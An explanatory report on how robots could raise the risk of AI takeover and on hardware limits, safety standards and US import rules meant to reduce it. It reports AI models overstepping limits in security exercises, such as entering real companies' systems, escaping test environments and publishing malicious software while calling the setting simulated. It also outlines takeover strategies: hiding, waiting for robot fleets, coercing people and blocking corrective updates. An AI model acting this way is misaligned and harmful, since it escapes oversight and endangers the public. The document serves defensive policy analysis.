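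Existing robots would also help an AI avoid notice. Turchin points out that people could see an AI building a workforce of ordinary robots and attack before the workforce was finished. He suggests a possible exception if every household already owned a robot, since people would have bought the robots for their own reasons. Of the arguments that robots add to takeover risk, this one depends most directly on the robots already in use.

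Shulman made a similar point about computers. Better software can improve every processor already in use, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. He expected an AI in the early stages of a takeover to prefer methods that need knowledge over those that need a lot of equipment. Using robots would normally require equipment, but remote updates could let an AI that has only knowledge use robots that already exist.

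### When AI could do without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay switched on, the systems would have to direct robots to constantly repair power equipment and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new data centres.

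Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this forecast with her in Asterisk. He put the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. They disagreed about robot hands, repair, scale and unwritten knowledge.

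Lee said dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up an object without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right force. He suspected that steel and plastic hands might always be worse at some tasks than living ones, which can heal after a cut. Cotra, who thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, wanted to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, robots might lack good hands only because nobody has yet found them profitable.

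Lee accepted that robots might not need good hands. Large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs.

**Repair.** Lee contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out within a week would not be worth buying. If 10 million robots each broke down once a week, someone would have to make about 1.4 million repairs a day and supply the parts.

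He also thought nobody could predict when robots would become reliable enough. Ten years earlier, Waymo's software had handled 99% of situations correctly, and forecasting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

**Scale.** Cotra asked whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would justify extrapolating it. Lee agreed that growth becomes predictable once a good design exists, but expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If today's stock of about 53,000 humanoids doubled every year, it would reach 10 million in under eight years and 100 million in about eleven. Cotra and Lee are therefore closer on growth than their forecasts suggest, and much of their disagreement is about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as that working prototype.

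**Unwritten knowledge.** Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs. An AI could face the same problem throughout the economy.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI to do this work because automating it would be profitable. AI systems might also learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned how profitable the automation would be, since chip factories have probably already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly for repairs. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips is outgrowing supply, so anything that makes new factories easier to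 build would be valuable.

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. Humanoid shipments more than doubled in 2026, which is some evidence for Cotra's position, but most of those robots do not yet do ordinary work.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why she thinks the final steps could be quick. She expects AI to take over AI research first and then learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, the main work left in supporting AI without people would be installing it in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. If she is right, every capable robot sold before then would shorten this last stage.

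### How many people an AI would still need

Robots could increase the risk well before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track that number, because if it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough to sustain an AI that had turned against everyone else.

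Lee doubts that it will fall so far soon. He agrees that an AI might be able to run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can replace them, but thinks this would take tens of millions of people because the remaining jobs are scattered. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest. If 20 million people support AI today, automating 99% of their work would still leave work equivalent to that of 200,000 people. That is far too many to recruit secretly, and about four times the number of humanoids shipped since the start of 2025, few of which could do such work.

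### People as a substitute for robots

An AI that could get people to act for it might not need robots to take over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AI systems without bodies for the same reason. Each system would need only human-level skill, because the danger would come from their numbers.

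Shulman described several ways AI systems could get human help. They could steal money and hire people who didn't know whom they were working for. They could threaten leaders, or threaten whole countries with biological weapons. They could also offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in return for workers, data centres and robot factories. He cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the conquering forces were local allies.

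There are limits to how far an AI could rely on people. Shulman acknowledged that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national army, and that many people resist persuasion. Hired people can also reveal the plan, refuse orders or change their minds, as human coup plotters have always had to consider. Robots would make these problems less likely, so they would add to the risk of a takeover unless the AI were already very good at managing people.

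An AI could also take control first and build robots later. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that humanity will probably not regain control once it is lost, which would give an AI billions of years to carry out its plans. On that view, a lack of robots might delay extinction without preventing a takeover.

### Dependence as a restraint

An AI that needs people has a reason not to kill them. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants that supply it with electricity. Robots that could do this work would remove that reason, and an AI might then attempt a takeover it would otherwise have avoided.

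Needing people for physical work would discourage AI systems from causing human extinction much more than from taking over. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while relying on people for important physical tasks. This dependence may also only delay a takeover attempt. In Shulman's main scenario, AI systems stay hidden while people build robots for them, so a growing robot industry would give them a reason to wait.

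Waiting is also risky for an AI. Shulman noted that people might discover the plot, or that a newer generation of AI might replace the plotters. A delay gives people more time to find out that something is wrong, but this helps only if they are looking for problems.

How much robots add depends on what an AI could do without them:

| What the AI can do | Likely result without robots | What a large installed base adds |
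|---|---|---|
| It cannot break into fleets or control them well | An attempt fails | Little |
| It can capture and direct machines, but cannot get enough people to work for it | People can stop it by refusing to work | The most: force, labour and less reason to wait |
| It can control enough people, or quickly invent its own means of production | An attempt probably succeeds | Little to its chance of success, though it may need people for less time |

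Cotra and Lee also disagree about the last row. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoids by inventing tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee thinks inventing such machines could take decades even for a very capable AI.

How much robots add to the risk also depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI stayed in the middle row for only a year or two, few capable robots would be available to it, because factories cannot expand that fast. If it stayed there for ten years while robot sales grew, the robots already in use could add much more to the risk.

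### Evidence on whether AI could get in

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every completed run. The network's designers had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Eight months earlier, the best result AISI had seen on a much easier network was 3 successes in 10 attempts.

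The test favoured the attacker in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of the earlier GPT-6 Astra that included real software and hardware. That model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none in the top category.

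Other tests involved industrial equipment, which has more in common with robots. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries. In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026).

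AI models have also entered real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models did so during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models' responses to this varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it.
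- An internal research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

Anthropic called this behaviour reckless and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

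Other developers and testers have seen similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions.

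These results make it more plausible that an AI could break into a robot maker's network, but none of them involved a robot fleet. If the maker kept its signing keys offline, an intruder in that network might still be unable to sign an update. The Mythos 5 package spread without anyone's signing key because the library let the model register its own account.

A model that gained access to robots might still be unable to use them well. Project Fetch showed that a model can quickly learn to operate an unfamiliar robot dog, but directing thousands of robots at once through useful physical work is much harder. The incidents show that a model can do serious harm while carrying out an ordinary assignment, but they are not evidence that AI systems want to take over. Such harm could be dangerous enough if the assignment involved a fleet of robots.

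### Recovering control

People would have the best chance of regaining control early on. Shulman said an AI would be most vulnerable while it depended on large data centres, which are easy to identify, so he expected it to begin in secret. He saw almost no chance of people regaining control late in a takeover. When Patel pointed out that the Taliban had outlasted a much better-equipped American army, Shulman replied that ethical and legal limits had held the Americans back, and that an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones.

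Most robots taken over by an AI would run out of power within a day if people could keep them from recharging, but people could do this only while they controlled the electricity supply. Cutting power over a wide area would also harm hospitals, water systems and homes, so authorities might hesitate to do it.

**Repair.** Without repairs, a captured fleet would shrink at a rate that depends on how reliable its robots are. If robots failed at random once a week on average, about 1% would still work after 30 days (e^(−30/7)), compared with 92% if they failed once a year. Lee says robots need to be reliable to succeed commercially, and that reliability would also make a captured fleet last longer. Once robots could repair each other and make their own spare parts, people could no longer stop them by waiting for them to break down.

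**Disconnection.** Robots with enough computing power on board would keep working if their maker's online service were shut down. Shulman noted that a model built to control one kind of equipment can omit most of a general model's knowledge, so it could run on much smaller computers. Captured robots might also block a corrective update, as Makris warned about Unitree's robots.

Disconnecting machines is harder when people depend on them. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15% of respondents to an industrial security survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. A country that relied on robots to run its warehouses, transport and power stations would probably find it even harder to manage without them.

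The people in charge also have to act in time. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA staged attacks on a water facility and a government organisation, and its testers got into both. The water facility quickly isolated the testers, but the government organisation never acted on its security alerts. Both tests were on ordinary computer networks, where nobody has to approach a machine to isolate it.

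Fleets with different software and separate keys would be harder to capture together, and any still under human control could keep essential services running. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of capturing each of five fleets, it would have only about a 3% chance of capturing all five. If all five relied on the same AI service, one break-in might be enough to capture them all. Two companies made most of today's humanoids, so there is little variety among them. Even a more varied market would not help much in Shulman's scenario, where compromised AI systems write the software for every maker.

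## Proposed hardware limits on remote reprogramming

RAND's paper on robot risks lists nine example policies for limiting what someone could do with hijacked robots, such as allowing software updates only by cable or requiring a radio receiver that makes a robot shut down safely. Vermeer and colleagues offer these as options and caution that adopting them would involve practical trade-offs. Factories already use some of the engineering, and have relied on separate safety circuits to stop dangerous machines for decades.

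Whether a limit is in hardware or software matters a great deal, because anyone who can replace a robot's software can change a top speed set in software. A limit imposed by a weaker motor or a separate circuit stays the same whatever the main computer runs. Several of RAND's proposals could be implemented in either hardware or software.

### Limits on the route into a robot

Under one proposal, a robot could receive new software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Vermeer and colleagues expect that robots would then get regular updates, no update could go wrong while a robot was working, and outsiders would have less chance to insert their own software.

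The effect on a whole fleet depends on how software reaches the charging stations. If the stations download it from the maker, a robot that charges every day will have the new version within a day. Urgent fixes would arrive quickly, but so would a harmful update that the maker had signed. If a person has to bring the software to each station, nobody can change a large fleet at once, but fixes also take longer. Suppose a maker has robots at 2,000 sites and 50 technicians who can each visit two sites a day. Updating the fleet would take 20 working days, so robots at the last sites would have a known flaw for about four weeks.

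A maker could reduce this conflict by sending small security fixes over the network and requiring an in-person visit only for new control models. The robot would then need hardware that blocked remote changes to the control model. So far, companies have moved towards more remote updating, as Boston Dynamics did with Spot.

Another proposal would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, such as an encrypted channel for a human controller. This would help against outsiders, including anyone trying to exploit flaws like those in Unitree's Bluetooth connection, but it would not restrict people who already have authorised access, such as the manufacturer's managers.

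The ban would also remove useful services. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, works with a cloud platform that manages whole fleets, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. Isola's scheme, in which a language model in a data centre moves the robot, would apparently be illegal because the model is not a human controller. Robots would still have radios under the ban, because other proposals on the same list require a secure link for human control and receivers for keep-away and shutdown signals, and each of those links would need protection.

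RAND's list also includes a rule that AGI could not build or download a robot's controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. A related rule would keep AGI out of the controller and allow only narrow AI, specialised for navigation and the robot's task. Vermeer and colleagues would still let an AGI model generate that narrow AI. People would then have to approve neural networks they cannot interpret, so the authorisation rule would prevent an AI from acting alone but would not ensure that the approval was well informed.

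The line between narrow and general AI is also hard to draw, because the robot control model π0.7 started as a general-purpose model for images and language. Approval takes time, and AgiBot's training system replaces weights too quickly for anyone to review them.

### Memory that an update cannot change

Two existing kinds of hardware, read-only memory and write-protect switches, could enforce such rules more firmly, although RAND's list includes neither. A factory fixes the contents of read-only memory when it makes the chip, and the processor can read but never rewrite them. Many processors keep their first start-up program there. A write-protect switch is a physical contact connected to a rewritable memory chip, which ignores commands to change the protected contents while the switch is on. Older Chromebooks used a screw on the circuit board as the switch, so changing the protected program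 required someone to open the case.

A mistake in read-only memory is permanent unless the maker replaces the chip, so makers put as little there as they can. A robot's routine for stopping safely and its maximum speed and force would be good candidates, since these rarely need to change. A control model would be poorly suited to read-only memory because it takes up several gigabytes and its maker wants to keep improving it. A switch could protect the control model and still allow updates, but someone would have to visit the robot for each one.

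Neither kind of memory helps if a model in a data centre controls the robot's movements, because that model can change without any change to the robot. No one appears to have publicly tested a general-purpose robot with a write-protect switch on its control software.

### Limits on the body

Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the speed, force and range of motion of some robots. A gardening robot could move slowly enough that bumping into someone would do little harm, and an elder-care robot could have a weak grip so that it would not pinch people while lifting them.

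A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A speed limit does not reduce the energy released when a robot falls over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that current humanoids average 163 cm and 66 kg. Such a robot has about 33 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but would release about 520 joules, nearly 16 times as much, if it fell and its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres. A speed limit therefore protects bystanders better from a wheeled robot than from a walking one.

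A robot can do harm with little speed or force, for example by pouring hot water onto someone or turning off a switch in a power station, and some useful tasks, such as lifting an elderly person out of bed, need a lot of force. Limits on speed and force would have to differ between jobs and would be hardest to set for a robot meant to do many jobs.

RAND also recommends giving robots only the computing power they need. But a robot that relied on a data centre for computing would need the kind of wireless connection that another proposal would ban.

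Safety features can also require a powerful computer. Agility is building IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computing module, into Digit's system for detecting people. The module has 128 gigabytes of memory, which at two bytes per parameter could hold a model of up to 64 billion parameters, about 13 times the size of π0.7. The hardware that helps a robot avoid hurting people by accident may therefore also let it run a much more capable model.

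### Independent safety controllers and emergency stops

An independent safety controller is a separate circuit that can stop or limit a robot whatever its main software commands. In a typical design:

1. Switches and sensors report whether someone has pressed the emergency stop, opened a gate or come too close.
2. The controller checks these signals through two separate channels, so that a single fault doesn't disable the protection.
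3. If the channels disagree or a signal disappears, the controller treats this as a danger.
4. It slows the robot or cuts the power that lets the motors produce force. The main computer cannot restore that power by itself.

Digit has a controller of this kind, rated at "performance level d" on a scale from a to e, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The rating allows a dangerous failure rate of between 0.1 and 1 per million hours. If 10,000 robots worked day and night for a year, there would be about 9 to 88 failures. Most would injure nobody, since a failure can cause injury only if someone needs the protection before a technician repairs the controller. The rating measures reliability, not resistance to deliberate attack.

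NVIDIA's module also contains a safety processor with its own power supply, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the main processors. NVIDIA presents this as a way to run powerful AI and safety functions in one unit. The safety processor runs software too, so it can protect against a hijacked control model only if ordinary updates cannot change that software. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot safety research organisation called Convergent Robotics, point out that a robot with capable hands might also be able to alter its own hardware, which would make its safety parts harder to protect.

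Cutting power to the motors works well for a factory arm, because brakes hold it in place, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this difference the "fail-passive gap". Makers can certify power-cutting stops for factory arms to the highest level, but nobody can yet certify an equivalent stop for a humanoid that has to balance. Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has halted safely.

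Prather and Keller include a possible scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to every part stops immediately |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's movement |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position |
| 4 | The robot always works in a way that would keep people safe if it suddenly lost power |

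Levels 2 and 3 need working motors, and level 3 also needs cameras and planning software. This creates a conflict for humanoids, because a gentler stop relies on more of the robot's software, but a stop that works on a hijacked robot should rely on as little of it as possible.

A separate, fixed stopping routine might resolve this. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes one for Unitree's G1 that researchers train once for each type of robot, regardless of its task. In simulation, it brought the robot to a stable standing position from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. It also estimates whether a standing stop is still possible, so the robot can switch to a controlled fall if it isn't. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also predicts whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state.

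A maker could in principle store a routine for stopping the robot in protected memory on a separate controller. The routine would still need reliable readings from the robot's balance sensors and enough battery power to finish the stop.

### Keep-away signals, remote shutdown and beacons

Three more of RAND's proposals use radio. Emitters at places such as oil refineries would signal robots and drones to stay away, a shutdown receiver would let authorities stop a robot, and a beacon would broadcast the robot's location and status.

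Drone makers already use a software version of the keep-away idea called geofencing, in which a drone compares its position with a map of restricted areas. A maker can easily remove a limit that exists only in software, as DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced its no-fly limits in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. A separate receiver with direct control over the motors would be harder to change, but sites would need emitters, and makers would have to agree on a common signal. The signal would not affect robots without the receiver, including nearly all of those now in use.

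A robot cannot always shut down safely by stopping where it is. A drone cannot stop its motors in mid-air without falling, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Vermeer and colleagues propose that the robot's first priority should be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to reach a safe place to wait for repair. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, similarly recommends that factories define approved "exit states" for robots whose authorisation to act has been withdrawn.

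No shutdown signal yet works across every maker's robots, but companies have built or are developing more limited ones. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld device that lets a person stop a humanoid immediately. Agility plans to ship the robot, Digit 5, in 2027. NVIDIA has a warehouse system that watches people and vehicles through fixed cameras and can slow or stop a robot.

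A universal stop signal would be a form of remote control. Whoever could send it could halt warehouse, delivery and hospital robots at once, so it would need at least as much protection as a maker's signing key. Even an authorised stop could do damage. If the 53,000 or so humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 all received the signal and 3.6% failed to stop upright, as in the G1 simulation, about 1,900 would fall. The real number would probably be much lower, because many robots would be standing still or switched off.

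*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) notes that lawmakers want kill switches for AI, although it is unclear who should use them, what they should shut off and when that would be justified. The same questions apply to robots. A short-range shutdown signal would limit the harm from misuse, but someone would have to get close to each robot to use it. Requiring several organisations to approve a national signal would prevent one of them from abusing it, but could delay the response to a real attack.

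Alt and colleagues observe that without a remote stop, shutting down a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, but that a permanent network connection creates security and privacy risks. A signal that can only stop robots is less dangerous than one that can steer them. Signals that relax a safeguard need more care. For example, NVIDIA's warehouse system can temporarily switch off a forklift's onboard safety system when the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, and restores it when someone enters. A mistaken all-clear could put a worker in danger, whereas a false stop would usually only interrupt work.

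A status beacon could show people nearby that an approaching robot was in the wrong place or out of contact with its operator, provided that the beacon did not get its information from the robot's main software. It would not stop the robot, and it would reveal a household robot's presence to anyone nearby. Most registered drones in the United States already have to broadcast their identity and location. According to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026), China has proposed a tamper-proof identifier for each humanoid, but the identifier is meant to trace who is responsible after an incident.

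The table shows how far each idea has got and whether makers could apply it to robots they have already sold.

| Proposal | Could makers add it to existing robots? | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only by cable | Often as a software setting; a permanent block needs new hardware | Some robots use manual updates; no system of authorised stations |
| Wireless signals only from authorised sources | Partly, through better software and fewer active radios | Encrypted links are common; the general ban is only on paper |
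| Human approval of AI-built controllers | Yes, by changing how the maker approves and signs software | Makers can require approval; the AI-specific rule is only on paper |
| Protected memory | Rarely, because it means changing chips or circuit boards | Common in computers; untested as a limit on robot control models |
| Lower speed and force | Yes in software; hardware limits need new parts | In use on factory arms that work near people |
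| Less onboard computing | Only by replacing the computer | Only on paper as a security rule |
| Independent safety controller | Sometimes on factory machines; difficult on humanoids | In wide use in factories, and fitted to Digit |
| Keep-away receiver | Possibly as an add-on with access to the controls | Drones have software versions; the radio version is only on paper |
| Universal shutdown signal | Possibly as an add-on, if the robot can stop safely | Only on paper; stop devices exist for single robots |
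| Status beacon | Yes, as a separate module | In use on drones; only on paper for humanoids |

### What robot safety standards require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its third edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, came out in February 2025. It sets requirements for safety-related stops and protection for people near a robot, among other things, and calls for the most important safety functions to reach performance level d. The new edition also added some cybersecurity requirements where a security failure could affect safety.

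Prather and Keller explain that this approach does not fit humanoids well because committees wrote the existing standards mainly for robots that are bolted down or stand stably without power. Ratings such as performance level d describe how often parts fail, but a humanoid can fall even when every part works, for example if someone pushes it or the floor is uneven. They therefore recommend also measuring how often a robot manages to keep or recover its balance. No published standard yet provides a test for this.

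An ISO committee is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance. Novanta, a company that takes part in the committee's working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. Novanta says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them.

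The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It excludes robots in homes, road vehicles, drones, and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. It would not cover humanoids in theme parks, shops or reception areas, which are among the main places where humanoids now work. ISO directs makers of non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. But Prather and Keller found that ISO 13482 refers to stability tests for wheelchairs and does not address robots that balance themselves.

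In September 2026, a guide for Robot Magazine found that none of five planned ISO texts on humanoids and mobile legged robots had been published, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). China may move faster. In August its industry ministry proposed developing at least 100 important humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December it put forward an ethics standard, one of nine planned mandatory standards that also cover mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording. UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. Because Chinese companies make most humanoids, strict Chinese requirements for updates could affect more of the world's supply than similar rules elsewhere.

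Most of this work is about accidents. Alt and colleagues argue that current standards focus on preventing forceful collisions and cover few other ways a robot could cause harm. Research has a similar emphasis. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### Least functionality and general-purpose robots

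Vermeer and colleagues borrow the principle of least functionality from computer security, which is that a system should have only the functions it needs, so that it can do less harm if it breaks or someone hijacks it. Robot designers would start with the simplest machine that can do the job and justify every additional sensor, joint, hand or processor. Regulators could require the same justification when a company wants to use the robot for something new.

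The principle would directly shrink the capability overhang, but it conflicts with the business case for general-purpose robots. A buyer may choose a humanoid because it can learn other jobs later, and makers such as Noetix plan to add abilities after the sale.

Specialisation could also raise production costs. Suppose a company replaced one general robot with eight specialised models that shared no parts, and made an eighth as many of each. Each model's total output would be three doublings lower. If the cost per robot fell 20% with each doubling, each specialised robot would cost nearly twice as much (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95). Shared motors and batteries would reduce the difference, and a simpler robot needs fewer parts.

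Some limits do help sell robots. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's new humanoid is designed to work safely close to people. This makes it useful in more workplaces. The Californian company Satyress advertises the limitations of ThreeHalves, a large four-legged rescue robot it is developing. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that the robot has fail-safe brakes, has trouble with ordinary doorways, and stops moving if someone pierces its air reservoirs. Buyers benefit directly from features that prevent accidents, but they have less reason to pay for limits on what their robot might learn to do in five years.

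Vermeer and colleagues at RAND propose rules that vary with the robot and where it is used. A robot vacuum cleaner would need few restrictions in a home but would be banned from a military command centre. They would ban general-purpose robots with both weapons and AGI from all civilian uses. They think broad bans on less dangerous robots would usually be neither desirable nor practical.

### Agreement and enforcement

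Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would avoid harming economic competitiveness. Companies and governments would first have to agree that a given limit was worth its cost. Authorities would then have to enforce it against makers who ignored it and legitimate companies that followed its wording but evaded its purpose. The paper also warns that inspections may be hard to scale to the number of robots in use.

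Random inspections could catch a prohibited design used throughout a company's range much more easily than a few robots that someone had secretly modified. If 1% of a maker's robots broke a rule, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. Findings about a motor would also stay valid longer than findings about software, which might change the next day.

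Rules for new models would take time to affect the installed base. If humanoids wear out within about three years, new ones could soon replace most of today's stock. Industrial robots last much longer, so many of today's would still be working in the mid-2030s without the new hardware. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to start designing the rules now, while changing robot designs is still relatively cheap.

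## Laws and import bans on connected robots, vehicles and drones

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of most foreign-made mobile robots from the American market by adding them to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The ban depends on where a robot comes from, whereas UN rules for vehicles and newer laws in the European Union and China depend on how well a maker protects its machines and their updates.

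The FCC must list equipment when national security agencies formally find that it poses a risk, and cannot list it on its own initiative. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent such a finding on 27 July. The agencies warned that hostile parties could use the data robots collect to watch Americans, help foreign intelligence services or "remotely commandeer the robots" (FCC, 2026). They also worried that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy.

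Their evidence came from security research, not from known attacks. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, it included the 2026 flaw that exposed cameras and floor plans in thousands of homes. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) describes the ban as preventive and notes that the ban names no confirmed campaign against robots in use.

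### What the robot ban covers

The ban applies to "advanced robotic devices". Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition, which has four parts. A robot must meet all of them:

1. It can move or navigate on the ground.
2. It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
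4. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The software can include neural-network weights and can run outside the robot, so a robot whose movements are controlled by a model in a data centre is still covered. The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots. It also covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, though the FCC confirmed this only in supplementary guidance, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

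The ban excludes connected cars, drones, trains, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed industrial arms, which make up most of the world's five million industrial robots. Other US rules deal with cars and drones.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs. This test comes from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign.

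Many American humanoids could fail this test. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, but the test requires foreign parts to make up less than 35%. A robot built in Texas with imported actuators would therefore fail, even if the actuators came from Japan or Germany. However, the government generally waives the component test for products sold off the shelf, according to both Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. If the waiver applies to a robot, its maker could use mostly Chinese parts as long as it manufactured the robot in the United States.

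Makers of foreign-produced robots have until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval. They must disclose their owners, the origin of every component, and who is responsible for software updates. They must also submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers, whatever it promises.

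The first robot approvals came on 9 September 2026 and covered four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to the FCC (2026). The robot entry had not changed by then, but it may become narrower, as other entries have. The law firm Cooley (2026) reported that an entry for power inverters, which the FCC added on the same day as the robots, had already become narrower. The FCC also exempted some drones within two weeks of listing them.

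### Robots already authorised or in use

Under the ban, anyone who owns a foreign robot can keep using it, and companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The ban does not stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots, although separate purchasing rules may. The number of foreign robots in the United States can therefore keep growing for years, as long as customers want the older models.

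Under an October 2025 order, the FCC can also stop imports and sales of equipment it has already authorised, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. BACL's *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes* reports that the FCC used this power in June 2026 against equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. Doing the same to robots would stop the number in use from growing but would not remove the robots people already have.

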